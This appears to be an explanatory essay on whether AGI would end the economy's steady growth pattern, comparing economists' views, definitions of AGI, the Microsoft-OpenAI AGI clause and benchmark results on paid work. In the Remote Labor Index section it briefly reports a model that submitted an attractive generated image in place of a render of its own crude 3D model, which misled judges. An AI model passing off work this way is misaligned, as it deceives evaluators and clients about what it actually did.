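# Would AGI break the economy's usual pattern, or is AI another wave of automation?

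## Two claims about AI and the economy

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that would match people across intellectual tasks. Some authors also require it to do physical work through robots. Several companies are trying to build it. Output in North America has grown at close to 2 percent a year for a very long time, even as electricity, cars and computers arrived, and economists and AI researchers disagree about whether AGI would end that pattern. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, traces the most urgent disputes over AI policy to this disagreement, which he describes as whether AI is "normal".

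### What each side holds

The threshold claim is that reaching AGI would change how the economy grows, and not only add to growth as earlier machines did. Its proponents argue from the scarcity of labour. Every earlier machine left some work to people, and a trained worker takes about twenty years to raise and educate. Once a machine can do all human work, its owner can copy it, and factories can produce labour. Cunningham's *Taking AGI Literally* defines AGI as a machine that does every task any human can do, including physical tasks, and concludes that standard economic models then predict effects without precedent in human history. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek focus on cognitive work and describe a shift from an economy in which human intelligence is the bottleneck to one in which intelligence is abundant. The AI researcher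 Steven Byrnes, answering comments on *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, rejects the comparison with earlier machines, writing that AGI "is not labor automation, it's something entirely new".

The automation-wave claim is that AI takes over some tasks, as earlier machines did, while growth and institutions keep their usual pattern. In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI as Normal Technology), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor class AI with electricity, computing and the internet. They expect its effects to arrive over decades, not suddenly at some level of capability. As machines make some tasks cheap, they expect people to move to tasks machines can't yet do. On whether AGI might in the long run bring growth of 10 percent a year, they answer "Maybe", but add that nobody has made clear how. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*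 (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth, which would still make the world very different after a few decades.

### The terms, in one small firm

A hypothetical accounting firm of six people, including the owner, prepares yearly accounts for 1,000 small businesses at $600 each. Each client takes 12 hours of work: 6 to enter receipts and match them with bank statements, 4 to prepare the accounts and chase missing papers, and 2 for the owner to review and sign the file. Each of these pieces of work is a task, which a person or a machine can do, and a job is a bundle of tasks. The work totals 12,000 hours a year, or 2,000 per person, so reviewing and signing take up the owner's whole year.

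Those hours are the firm's labour. Its capital is the office, the computers and the software. If we ignore what it buys from other firms, its output is $600,000, and its labour productivity, or output per hour worked, is $50. If the firm pays its workers $400,000, the labour share, the part of income that workers receive, is two-thirds. The economist Robin Hanson gives about the same figure for rich countries in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*.

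Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. If the same six people in the same office find a better order of work and finish 1,100 clients instead of 1,000, the extra 10 percent is TFP. If they reach 1,100 because the owner bought faster computers, labour productivity rises just as much, but some of the gain comes from capital. In *No need to run from the robots*, Partridge interviews Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, who estimates that a decade of AI would add 0.6 to 0.8 percent to TFP in the United States but about 1.5 percent to GDP. The GDP figure is larger because it includes the effect of the investment that AI would attract.

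The remaining term is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. A bookkeeping program can replace a bookkeeper at entering receipts, but entering more receipts can't replace the owner's review. When the elasticity is below 1, every input is essential, and adding more of one can raise output only so far without more of the others.

If software takes over everything except the owner's two hours of review, one person can serve the 1,000 clients, and output per hour, valued at the old fees, rises sixfold. But the firm cannot take on another client, because the owner has no hours left. The review is a weak link, meaning a task that production requires and that stays slow or scarce. On the automation-wave claim, the other five people find work that machines cannot yet do, and the economy gains whatever they produce. On the threshold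 claim, the software can review the files too, so the owner can open many more firms, paying only for the computing.

### What makes the real economy complex

In Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025), Cowen gives the general argument for a slow AI take-off, which is that the stronger AI becomes, the more the weaknesses of everything else limit output.

Tasks depend on one another, as in the accounting firm. Cowen uses the O-ring model, in which the worst performer determines the productivity of the whole, and compares it to a basketball team whose opponents keep shooting over its weakest defender. He expects that people will soon be the weakest performers where they work with AI, so most further improvements in the AI will be wasted.

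Production also needs energy, land, minerals and computing equipment. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) lists all of these among the things that could stay scarce after AGI. The economist Ben Jones, whose work Agrawal and colleagues summarise, finds that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would limit the speed of innovation even if machine intelligence were unlimited.

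Organisations also limit AI's effect on the economy. Someone has to turn a capable model into a product, train staff to use it and change who does what. Most firms have arranged their work so that it rarely needs a genius. In an economic model by Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, managers therefore have little use at first for a sudden supply of geniuses. The law adds further limits. A tax authority may require a human signature, and Cowen points out that ten times as many good ideas for drugs would still have to pass through the same approval office.

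Finally, people have to want to buy what is produced. A small business needs only one set of accounts a year, however cheap accounts become, and its owner will spend the savings on something else. Cowen expects sectors with slow productivity growth, many of them governmental or subsidised, to take a rising share of the economy, and this shift gets stronger as AI improves in other sectors.

Cunningham answers most of these objections. If human labour is still the bottleneck somewhere, then machines cannot yet do everything, and AGI in his sense has not arrived. Regulation would hold, but the rewards for evading it would grow with the output it prevented. A taste for human-made services would affect who earns the income, but the output of every other good would keep doubling. His reply about regulation is a guess about politics. His reply about bottlenecks is sound when the bottleneck is human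 labour, though only by definition. It does not address energy, land or experiments that take a fixed time, and Cunningham accepts that fixed inputs must eventually limit growth.

The two sides divide over adoption in a similar way. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, cites Byrnes's argument that skilled immigrants fit into an economy at once, without decades of complementary invention, and that AGI could do whatever they do. An employer using a copy of a proven system would also avoid the risk of a bad hire. This argument is persuasive for a machine that really resembles a worker, but much less so for software that needs a new product built around it in each trade.

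Complexity is also a reason to distrust the calculations. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, the economist Matt Clancy warns that growth models leave out a great deal, and that omissions that are harmless near 2 percent growth may matter a lot far outside that range. His opponent, Tamay Besiroglu, replies that growth has accelerated before, since it is much faster today than it was before the Industrial Revolution. What counts as the economy's usual pattern therefore depends on how far back one looks.

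### The arithmetic of growth

Growth compounds, so an economy that grows at a rate *g* each year is (1 + *g*)ⁿ times its original size after *n* years. Modest differences in the rate therefore become large differences in size over time.

| Growth per year | Size after 15 years (start = 1) | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.35 | 35 |
| 2.5% | 1.45 | 28 |
| 4.7% | 2 | 15 |
| 15% | 8 | 5 |
| 30% | 51 | 2.6 |

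The 2.5 percent row is Cowen's forecast, which he repeated in a talk recorded in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). After 15 years, growth at that rate would leave the economy about 8 percent larger than 2 percent growth would. That is a lot of money, but the difference would be hard to notice in any single year. The 15 and 30 percent rows show explosive growth, meaning growth far above historical rates. Authors use different thresholds for the term, so a forecast of explosive growth needs to include a figure.

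Automation can raise the level of output without permanently raising the growth rate. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a calculation in which automating all cognitive labour raises GDP by 19 percent over a few decades. Spread over twenty years, that gain would add about 0.9 percentage points a year to growth, after which the boost would end. Even a large one-time gain fits the automation-wave claim, whereas the threshold claim requires growth to stay high after the first round of automation ends.

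### Where the threshold idea came from

The idea was originally about science. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good 1959), the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine good enough to design a better machine, and expected an "explosion" after which people would no longer need to work. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good 1962), he explained that by "explosive" he meant far faster than had ever occurred in any science, and guessed that the explosion would happen in 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought this unlikely. The paper usually cited is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1965), which defines such a machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, including the design of machines.

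The term AGI came later. Mark Gubrud used it in 1997 in writing about fully automated military production, and Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularized it from about 2002. AGI is a less demanding standard than Good's machine because it only has to match people.

Hanson gave the idea an economic form, in which growth speeds up once machines match human ability, even if no machine redesigns itself. He pictures tasks as a landscape, with the most human ones on high ground and machines as a rising sea. For centuries the water has crept up a slope, covering some tasks and making those still dry more valuable. But if a machine comes close to human ability in general, a vast number of tasks lie at almost the same height, and a small further rise floods them all. Growth then speeds up because people can build machine workers faster than they can raise children, and because the cost of computing falls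 faster than the economy grows.

Hanson adds a historical argument. World output doubled about every 900 years under farming and now doubles about every 15 (the 4.7 percent row of the table). The shift from hunting to farming was also abrupt. He estimates that it sped up growth roughly 250-fold, and that the later shift sped it up roughly 60-fold. Another jump of either size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. (Hanson writes "from a week to a month", which does not match his own factors.) Two jumps are weak evidence for a law, and he concedes that the record becomes more speculative further back, but they do show that growth rates have changed by large factors before.

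### Two questions that people run together

People can disagree about whether AGI would break the economy's usual pattern, and also about whether present systems lead to AGI. A yes or no to one question doesn't settle the other, so there are four possible positions.

| | Present systems lead to AGI | Present systems do not |
|---|---|---|
| **AGI would break the pattern** | Jack Clark (by inference) | Patel; Daron Acemoglu (in part) |
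| **AGI would not break it** | Cowen | Yann LeCun (by inference) |

Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, sees a 60 percent chance that by 2028 AI will be improving itself, with each model building a better one, according to Thompson. His forecast is about AI research, not GDP, so placing him in the table requires some inference. Among economists, Agrawal and colleagues come close to the same position. They write that if the technologists get near their goal, "there's no way the economy is going to be the same", but they call both the timing and the feasibility uncertain.

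Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, expects AGI within a decade or two and thinks most people underestimate how much it would change. He does not think the systems of late 2025 were close, because they could not learn on the job. His example is a biologist deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. Engineers could train a model to do this, but each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and training a model separately for every such task would cost more than it earned. Acemoglu shares part of this view. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, that truly huge productivity gains would require "something close to AGI", and he doubts that AGI is near. He has not said that AGI would make growth explode.

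Cowen holds the opposite view. On the day OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, he wrote in Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025) that he seriously thought it was AGI, and that AGI is "not much of a social event per se". His doubts are about everything around the technology rather than the technology itself.

LeCun, a Turing Award winner who used to lead AI research at Meta, said at Davos that large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence (Fortune, 2026). *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'* (Angelo, 2026) quotes him as seeing "nothing qualitatively different" from earlier technological revolutions in their effect on the economy. He was talking about the present revolution and might judge a true AGI differently. In *Dario Is Wrong* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), he tells the public to listen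 to economists, including Brynjolfsson and Acemoglu. But Brynjolfsson expects AGI to transform the economy, and Acemoglu treats its arrival as decisive for productivity, so deferring to economists does not settle the matter.

The table leaves out Cunningham, Narayanan and Kapoor because their arguments do not depend on whether present systems lead to AGI. The threshold claim is conditional, so failures of current models do not refute it and strong results in mathematics do not establish it. Some of the disagreement may also be about what "AGI" means. Cowen used the term for a program that cannot do physical work, whereas Cunningham reserves it for a machine that does every human task, so both could be right about the systems they describe.

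For that reason the judgement has to begin with the definition:

1. Choose a definition of AGI that someone could test, and state whether it includes physical work.
2. Compare present systems with that definition.
3. Calculate growth if AI is another wave of automation, and again if AI can do all work.
4. Look for the tasks and materials that would still limit output, and ask whether automated research would loosen those limits.
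5. Allow for the time that adoption takes, and for changes in firms and government.
6. Read the economic data for signs of a break.
7. Write a forecast with a number, a date and a named statistic that will settle it.

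## Choosing a definition of AGI that can be tested

No test of AGI is generally accepted, and the published definitions measure different things. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told an interviewer, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, so nobody can check whether they were right.

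A forecaster needs a definition of AGI that would let a believer and a sceptic agree on whether a given system qualifies. To judge a definition, the forecaster can ask whether anyone can observe that a system meets it, whether it covers physical work, whether it specifies cost and speed as well as ability, and whether it already includes the economic result the forecaster wants to predict.

### What the main definitions measure

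The best-known definition is in OpenAI's April 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). "Most" could refer to the number of tasks, the hours they take or the wages they earn. "Outperform" could mean better work, or work that is good enough and cheaper. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd takes the charter to mean that an employer would prefer the AI to a person for almost any job. This interpretation takes price into account, but it isn't stated in OpenAI's definition.

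The AI researcher Julian Togelius (2024), in *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, adds that the work covered by an economic definition changes over time. Work loses much of its value when machines take it over, and people find other valuable work, as they did when most of them left farming. One remedy is to define AGI by the work that existed on a fixed date. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, describes a version common among forecasters, in which AI qualifies if it could automate more than 90 percent of the economic roles of 2025, whether or not firms have adopted it.

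*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, grades systems on how many tasks they can do and how well they do them. A "competent" AGI would match the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and an "expert" one would reach the 90th percentile. The framework replaces a yes-or-no question with a grid and states which humans to compare with. But as Aguilera Briones notes, the paper describes what good tests would cover without supplying any. Todd still counts the framework among the most prominent definitions. In March 2026, DeepMind published a list of ten cognitive abilities for measuring progress, according to *DeepMind Just Defined AGI*.

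*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) supplies tests for whether an AI at least equals a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its mental skills. The abilities tested come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. The ten abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Testers can give the tasks to a system by hand. Each ability counts for 10 percent of the score, and a system that scores 100 percent is an AGI.

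GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories. The project page of Hendrycks and colleagues lists no later model, so the scores cover AI only up to 2025.

Adding up the marks hides individual weaknesses. A system that could retain nothing new might still score 90 percent, although few firms would keep a bookkeeper who couldn't remember clients from one day to the next. Only a score of 100 percent rules out such gaps. Aguilera Briones raises a harder problem, which is that psychologists validated these tests on people. Someone who can repeat a long list of words usually has many other abilities too, but nobody has established that this is true of machines. Hendrycks and colleagues also leave out physical skills, and they warn that their score does not directly predict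 automation.

Economists tend to define AGI by the work it could do. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, writes the amount of any kind of work ω that an economy completes as

X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω)/α(ω)

where L is the human labour spent on it, Q is the computing power spent on it, and α is the computing power that replaces one unit of human labour. If no computer can do the work, α is infinite. AGI exists once α is finite for every kind of valuable work. That includes physical work, with computers controlling machines, and even therapy, where Restrepo supposes that enough computing could make up for the lack of a human touch.

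Restrepo stresses that AGI in this sense makes automation feasible but not necessarily practical. He puts the economy's peak computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second, and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. If replacing a worker took as much computing as a brain performs, that capacity could replace between 1,000 and 100,000 workers. Cunningham starts his growth calculation with 100 million human-equivalent AGIs, roughly one for each advanced AI chip likely to exist in 2030. Part of the gap comes from the growing number of chips, but much of it comes from different assumptions about how much computing it takes to replace a worker. AGI by Restrepo's definition could therefore arrive and leave the economy unchanged for years. His definition is also impossible to refute, because when a computer fails at a task, α may be infinite or nobody may have used enough computing.

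Cunningham sets the strictest standard because his "every task" includes robot work and the rarest skills, so no single person could pass. Nobody could test a system on every task, but one clear failure would show that it is not AGI. The difficulty is that the definition rules out any remaining human bottleneck, as his reply about bottlenecks showed.

The newest of these definitions comes from *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026). Legg helped popularize the term AGI. The paper defines "minimal AGI" as a level of ability, although Imas introduced the work by writing that the group defines such thresholds "based on how they transform the economy". The AI must at least match the average person, working alone, in competence and in coordination, which means working well with others as an organisation grows. The category excludes AI that beats the best human at every task, or that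 coordinates so well that a larger firm always produces more per worker. An economic model determines the thresholds, but people can apply them without waiting for GDP figures.

This standard is lower than it sounds. In the paper's example, coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers the reverse. Imas and colleagues combine the two skills with a harmonic mean, which a low score pulls down sharply, so a specialist working alone has a competence of only 1.8. The average across the example population is 1.69, so an AI that scored 2 at both skills would pass on competence, although any coder would code far better. A firm with equal numbers of coders and writers would reach 5, so a minimal AGI could be less competent than an ordinary human team.

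| Definition | Can anyone observe it? | Physical work | Cost and speed | Assumes the economic result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | Hard to judge before wide use | Not stated | Not stated | Partly, since it refers to economic value |
| DeepMind's levels (2023) | In principle, but without a set of tests | Excluded | Not fixed | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) | Yes | Excluded | Speed on simple tasks only | No |
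| Restrepo (2025) | Success yes, failure no | Included | Not fixed | No, growth also needs abundant computing |
| Cunningham (2026 draft) | One failure disproves it | Included | Not fixed | Partly, since no human bottleneck can remain |
| Imas and colleagues (2026) | In principle, if someone can measure coordination | Depends on the skills listed | Cost is a separate number | No, but an economic model sets the levels |

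None of the six definitions limits how much a machine's work may cost or how long it may take. This is a serious gap for an economic forecast, because a firm will not spend $5,000 on computing to replace an hour of work that costs $50.

### The argument that AGI is not a milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a better definition would help. In AI as Normal Technology, they compare AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a clear milestone for the Manhattan Project because the explosion was unmistakable and its effects were immediate. They expect neither to be true of AGI. A definition has to describe the AI system, but people care about AGI because of its effects on the world, and those depend on the products, laws and organisations around the system. People could therefore tell only in hindsight whether a system had been AGI in the sense that matters, so a company's announcement that it had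 built AGI would give businesses and governments nothing to act on.

They find a fault in every kind of definition. The charter defines AGI by the state of the world, which nobody can test in a laboratory. For example, an AI cannot outperform a medical researcher unless people let it run large experiments on patients, which they should not and will not do. Definitions that require real understanding are hard to test because it is hard to see what happens inside a model. Definitions based on test scores encourage developers to train for the test.

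The complaint about test scores is a strong objection to published questions, but a weaker one to unseen tasks drawn from real jobs. For the medical researcher, a tester can record ability separately from permission. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make a similar distinction between an AI's capability and the power that people give it.

Even if no level of ability is special, gradual progress in AI can still lead to a different pattern of economic growth. Todd accepts that any threshold for AGI is arbitrary, because generality and skill are both matters of degree. He sets it at the human level because an AI with a narrower range remains a tool that makes people more productive, whereas one that can do almost everything is more like adding workers.

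The accounting firm shows how this could happen without a jump. If software does a share *s* of the hours that each client takes, an hour of human work produces 1/(1 − *s*) times as much as before. At 50 percent, output per human hour doubles. At 83 percent, where only the owner's review is left, it rises sixfold. At 99 percent it rises a hundredfold, and at 100 percent human hours no longer limit output at all. An improvement in the software that raises its share by one percentage point adds only 2 percent to output per human hour if the share was 50 percent, but doubles it if the share was 98 percent.

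This arithmetic assumes free computing, unlimited demand for accounts, and no new human tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the last assumption, and a definition cannot settle that disagreement. They do accept that a marked change in the GDP growth rate would be a good indicator of a fundamental change in the economy. Their argument is a reason not to treat an announcement of AGI as a signal, but the threshold claim never depended on being able to see the moment AGI arrives.

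### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

For almost seven years, Microsoft and OpenAI had a commercial reason to decide what would count as AGI, because Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI achieved it. When Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The public definition of AGI was in OpenAI's charter. Willison, who traced the clause through OpenAI's announcements, remarks that such an agreement needs a more concrete definition.

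The next version was based on profits. In December 2024 the news outlet The Information reported that, under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Accountants can measure profits, but judging whether systems are able to generate them requires a forecast.

Profit is also a poor measure of what a machine can do. If several companies each built a machine that did all human work, competition could push their prices down towards the cost of computing, and none of them might earn $100 billion. A company with a narrow but very popular product could earn that much without being close to AGI. If OpenAI earned the full amount in a single year, that would be roughly 0.3 percent of US output, which is consistent with AI being another wave of automation.

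In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any AGI declaration by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The panel addressed a conflict of interest, since OpenAI stood to gain from its own declaration. But the experts would still need a definition to apply, and the public knew the contract's definition only from press reports. In February 2026 the companies said that this definition had not changed.

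The clause was gone two months later. OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that its payments to Microsoft would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", at the same percentage and up to a cap. The news story *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* gives the percentage as 20 percent of revenue. Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison infers from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applies, and The Decoder also reports that it is gone.

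Both companies had lawyers and a great deal of money at stake, and they replaced AGI with calendar dates and a cap. When Brockman said in September that AGI was here, his remark therefore did not affect what either company owed the other. The change suggests that a panel is no substitute for a rule that outsiders can read. It doesn't prove that AGI is untestable, because the companies had other reasons to renegotiate. OpenAI gained the right to sell through any cloud provider, and Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

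### When the definition changes during the argument

The most common error in debates about AGI is to switch definitions partway through an argument. Someone might argue that GPT-6 Astra beats most people on many tests and is therefore AGI, that AGI would make output double every year, and that output will therefore soon double every year. The first step defines AGI by test scores, but the second defines it as Cunningham's machine that does every task. The same error can support the opposite conclusion, that AGI does not affect growth, because present systems are AGI and growth is ordinary. Todd has this second argument in mind when he calls it "rhetorically deflationary" to insist that AGI is already here.

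Aguilera Briones examined a claim of this kind, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The study tested the claim against five types of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, and only the type based on performance on chosen tasks supported it. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues also compares AI with a well-educated adult, but it did not support the claim because it requires full marks across the whole range of ten abilities. Aguilera Briones did all the grading alone, and others might grade some cases differently, but good results on many tasks would still fall short of that requirement.

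Careful writers make the mistake too. Cunningham discusses a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which experts expected rapid AI progress to add only about 1.5 percent to growth compared with slow progress. He calls the survey's rapid scenario "pretty close" to his definition of AGI, but in that scenario AI surpasses people only in "most cognitive and physical tasks". In the accounting firm, AI could do "most" of the work by taking over 10 hours out of 12, and the owner's remaining two hours would still limit the number of clients. The experts may well have guessed too low, but their answer does not contradict a calculation that depends on AI surpassing people in every task.

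Wording can also shift forecasts by decades. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys in which the median forecast is 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Machines that could do every task could also do every job, so much of the 69-year gap probably comes from how people understood the two phrases.

A writer can catch the error by replacing "AGI" with its full definition wherever the word occurs. If a step no longer follows from the one before it, the definition has changed.

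### A definition to write down

For an economic forecast, it makes sense to start from a list of paid tasks fixed at a given date, which deals with Togelius's moving target. An independent body should draw the tasks at random and keep them unpublished, so that nobody can pick favourable ones or train for them. The sample must include projects that take weeks, or it will favour short exercises. Where the law reserves a task for people, reviewers can judge the work on quality alone. Testers should replace any task that would be unethical to test, such as an experiment on patients, and report the change.

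The definition must also specify which tools the AI may use. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI explores unfamiliar environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the organisers' standard setup. AGI Society reports that it scored 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. A reasonable ceiling on the AI's cost is what a skilled worker would charge, which Todd uses in his threshold for remote work.

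The pass mark is a choice. At 95 percent, people would still have to do a twentieth of the hours of work if the failed tasks were of ordinary length, so output per human hour could rise about twentyfold before human labor limited it again. Meeting the definition would therefore not settle whether growth explodes. The sampling error at that mark is about 1.4 percentage points either way with 1,000 tasks and about 4 points with 100, though a 100-task test would be much cheaper to run.

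Aguilera Briones recommends recording who wrote a definition, who profits from it, who certifies the result and who may revise it. A forecaster should therefore name the independent body and forbid changes after the forecast begins. GDP, employment and profits stay out of the definition, so that they can serve as evidence afterwards. Physical work gets a separate version:

> **Cognitive AGI** exists from the date when a single AI system, with tools named in advance and no human help, first passes at least 950 of 1,000 unpublished tasks. An independent body draws the tasks at random, in proportion to the wages paid for them, from the paid work people did in the United States in 2025 that a person can do entirely through a computer. The system passes a task if it takes no longer and costs no more than a median qualified worker, and if expert reviewers, who do not know who did the work, rate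 the result at least as good as that worker's. **AGI including physical work** exists from the date when a single AI system first meets the same standard on 1,000 tasks drawn from all paid work, using robots where it needs them.

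## Comparing present systems with the definition

Nobody has run the 1,000-task test for cognitive AGI, so forecasters have to rely on the closest existing tests. The most useful ones give an AI a piece of paid work and measure whether a client would accept the result. On the best of these, the strongest public system of late 2026 succeeds about 40 percent of the time, compared with the 95 percent the definition requires.

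### The Remote Labor Index

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built a test from work that freelancers had already done. They started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. They excluded work that needs physical labour, a team or conversation with the client, and work that judges could not easily inspect in a web browser. The test contains 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

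Each project has a written brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The AI receives the brief and the files. Three people compare its work with the professional's, and each decides whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as the commissioned job. The automation rate is the share of projects in which a majority says yes. In the first round, the judges agreed 94 percent of the time and needed about 11 minutes per project.

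The Center for AI Safety, which developed the test with the company Scale AI, also tried an AI judge. According to the center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, this judge passed 17.9 percent of the work by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human judges passed 6.3 percent. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a render of its crude 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the model.

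| Date | Best system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Better models explain only part of the rise. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the first systems had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July each system had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the money ran out. The last jump is probably due more to the model itself. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which gives the November figure, lists 17.9 percent for the previous version, Fable 5.1, and 20.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects the sampling error is about 6 percentage points either way,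 so a gap of 20 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

The definition also limits cost. In July the testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. If every attempt had used the full amount, each accepted project would have cost about $950, which is more than the average freelancer charged. At a success rate of 41.3 percent, each would have cost about $360. These figures are upper limits, because many attempts cost less than $150. AI already seems to be cheaper than freelancers on large projects, but it may not be on small ones.

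### From projects to jobs

A score of 41 percent does not mean that AI can replace 41 percent of freelancers, because the client does not know beforehand which projects will succeed. The length of a project is a poor guide. The Center for AI Safety found that the success rate did not fall on projects that take people longer. The models failed at transcribing music, which is quick for a skilled person, but finished some coding in minutes that takes a person hours. The client therefore has to inspect everything. Eleven minutes of inspection is well worth spending to get 11.5 hours of work, provided that the client can judge the work as well as the test's judges could and has someone to call when it fails.

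The projects are also more clearly defined than jobs. Brand and Burnham note that the AI gets one complete set of instructions and returns one set of files. An employee has to find out what a client wants, ask again when the answer is unclear, and remember the firm's policies. Brand and Burnham expect that even near-perfect scores would change jobs without eliminating them, with people spending more of their time planning, delegating and checking. Mazeika and colleagues also accept that an AI with a perfect score could still do worse than people at the kinds of work their test left out.

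The Remote Labor Index may be too hard in one respect. Judges must be able to see or hear the results, so it contains a lot of video, 3D modelling and design, at which AI has been weak. In February 2026, when the best score on the index was 4 percent, GPT-5.2 Pro equalled or beat professionals on 74 percent of the tasks in OpenAI's GDPval, a test of mostly research and writing tasks from 44 occupations. A sample weighted by wages would include more of that writing, but also more of the meetings and half-explained requests that both tests omit. The pass rate on the 1,000-task test could therefore be well above or below 41 percent.

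A test that the research group Epoch AI based on its own work makes 95 percent look unlikely. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it expects of its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65 percent of the marks on average. In November Epoch tested the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra alongside four other models, and none met the standard for an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

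Eleven tasks at one research organisation are a small sample, but they show how a system can score fairly well and still fail at the job. If an article meets two-thirds of an editor's requirements, an editor still has to finish it.

### Results in mathematics and physics

The same generation of systems has done things that almost no person can do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that during testing the models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. They also formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it so that a computer can check every step.

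The black-hole results are strong evidence against the idea that such systems can only rearrange what people already know. Success of this kind is weaker evidence about how they would perform in an ordinary job. A theorem specifies the task completely and a proof checker can determine exactly whether a proof is correct, but few requests from a manager come with a complete specification or an exact test of the result.

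Current models' abilities are uneven even among technical subjects. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, according to Latent Space. Yet Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, ranks it behind Fable 5.1 at software engineering. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, similarly found that GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on 206 tasks from 11 fields, such as law, finance and chip design, but was poor at software engineering. A firm that replaced a worker with one model would get that model's weaknesses too, although it could buy several models.

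### What the systems still lack

In 2025 Patel objected that AI could not learn on the job. Todd's list of gaps in April 2026 still included learning from more than about a week of experience, along with judging how confident to be and dealing with people who are trying to cheat. He also gave the example that the best models could not finish a children's Pokémon game, but in June Anthropic reported that Fable 5 had completed Pokémon FireRed from screen images alone. Anthropic also reported that keeping notes in files improved Fable 5's play at Slay the Spire, a strategy card game, three times as much as it had improved an earlier model's.

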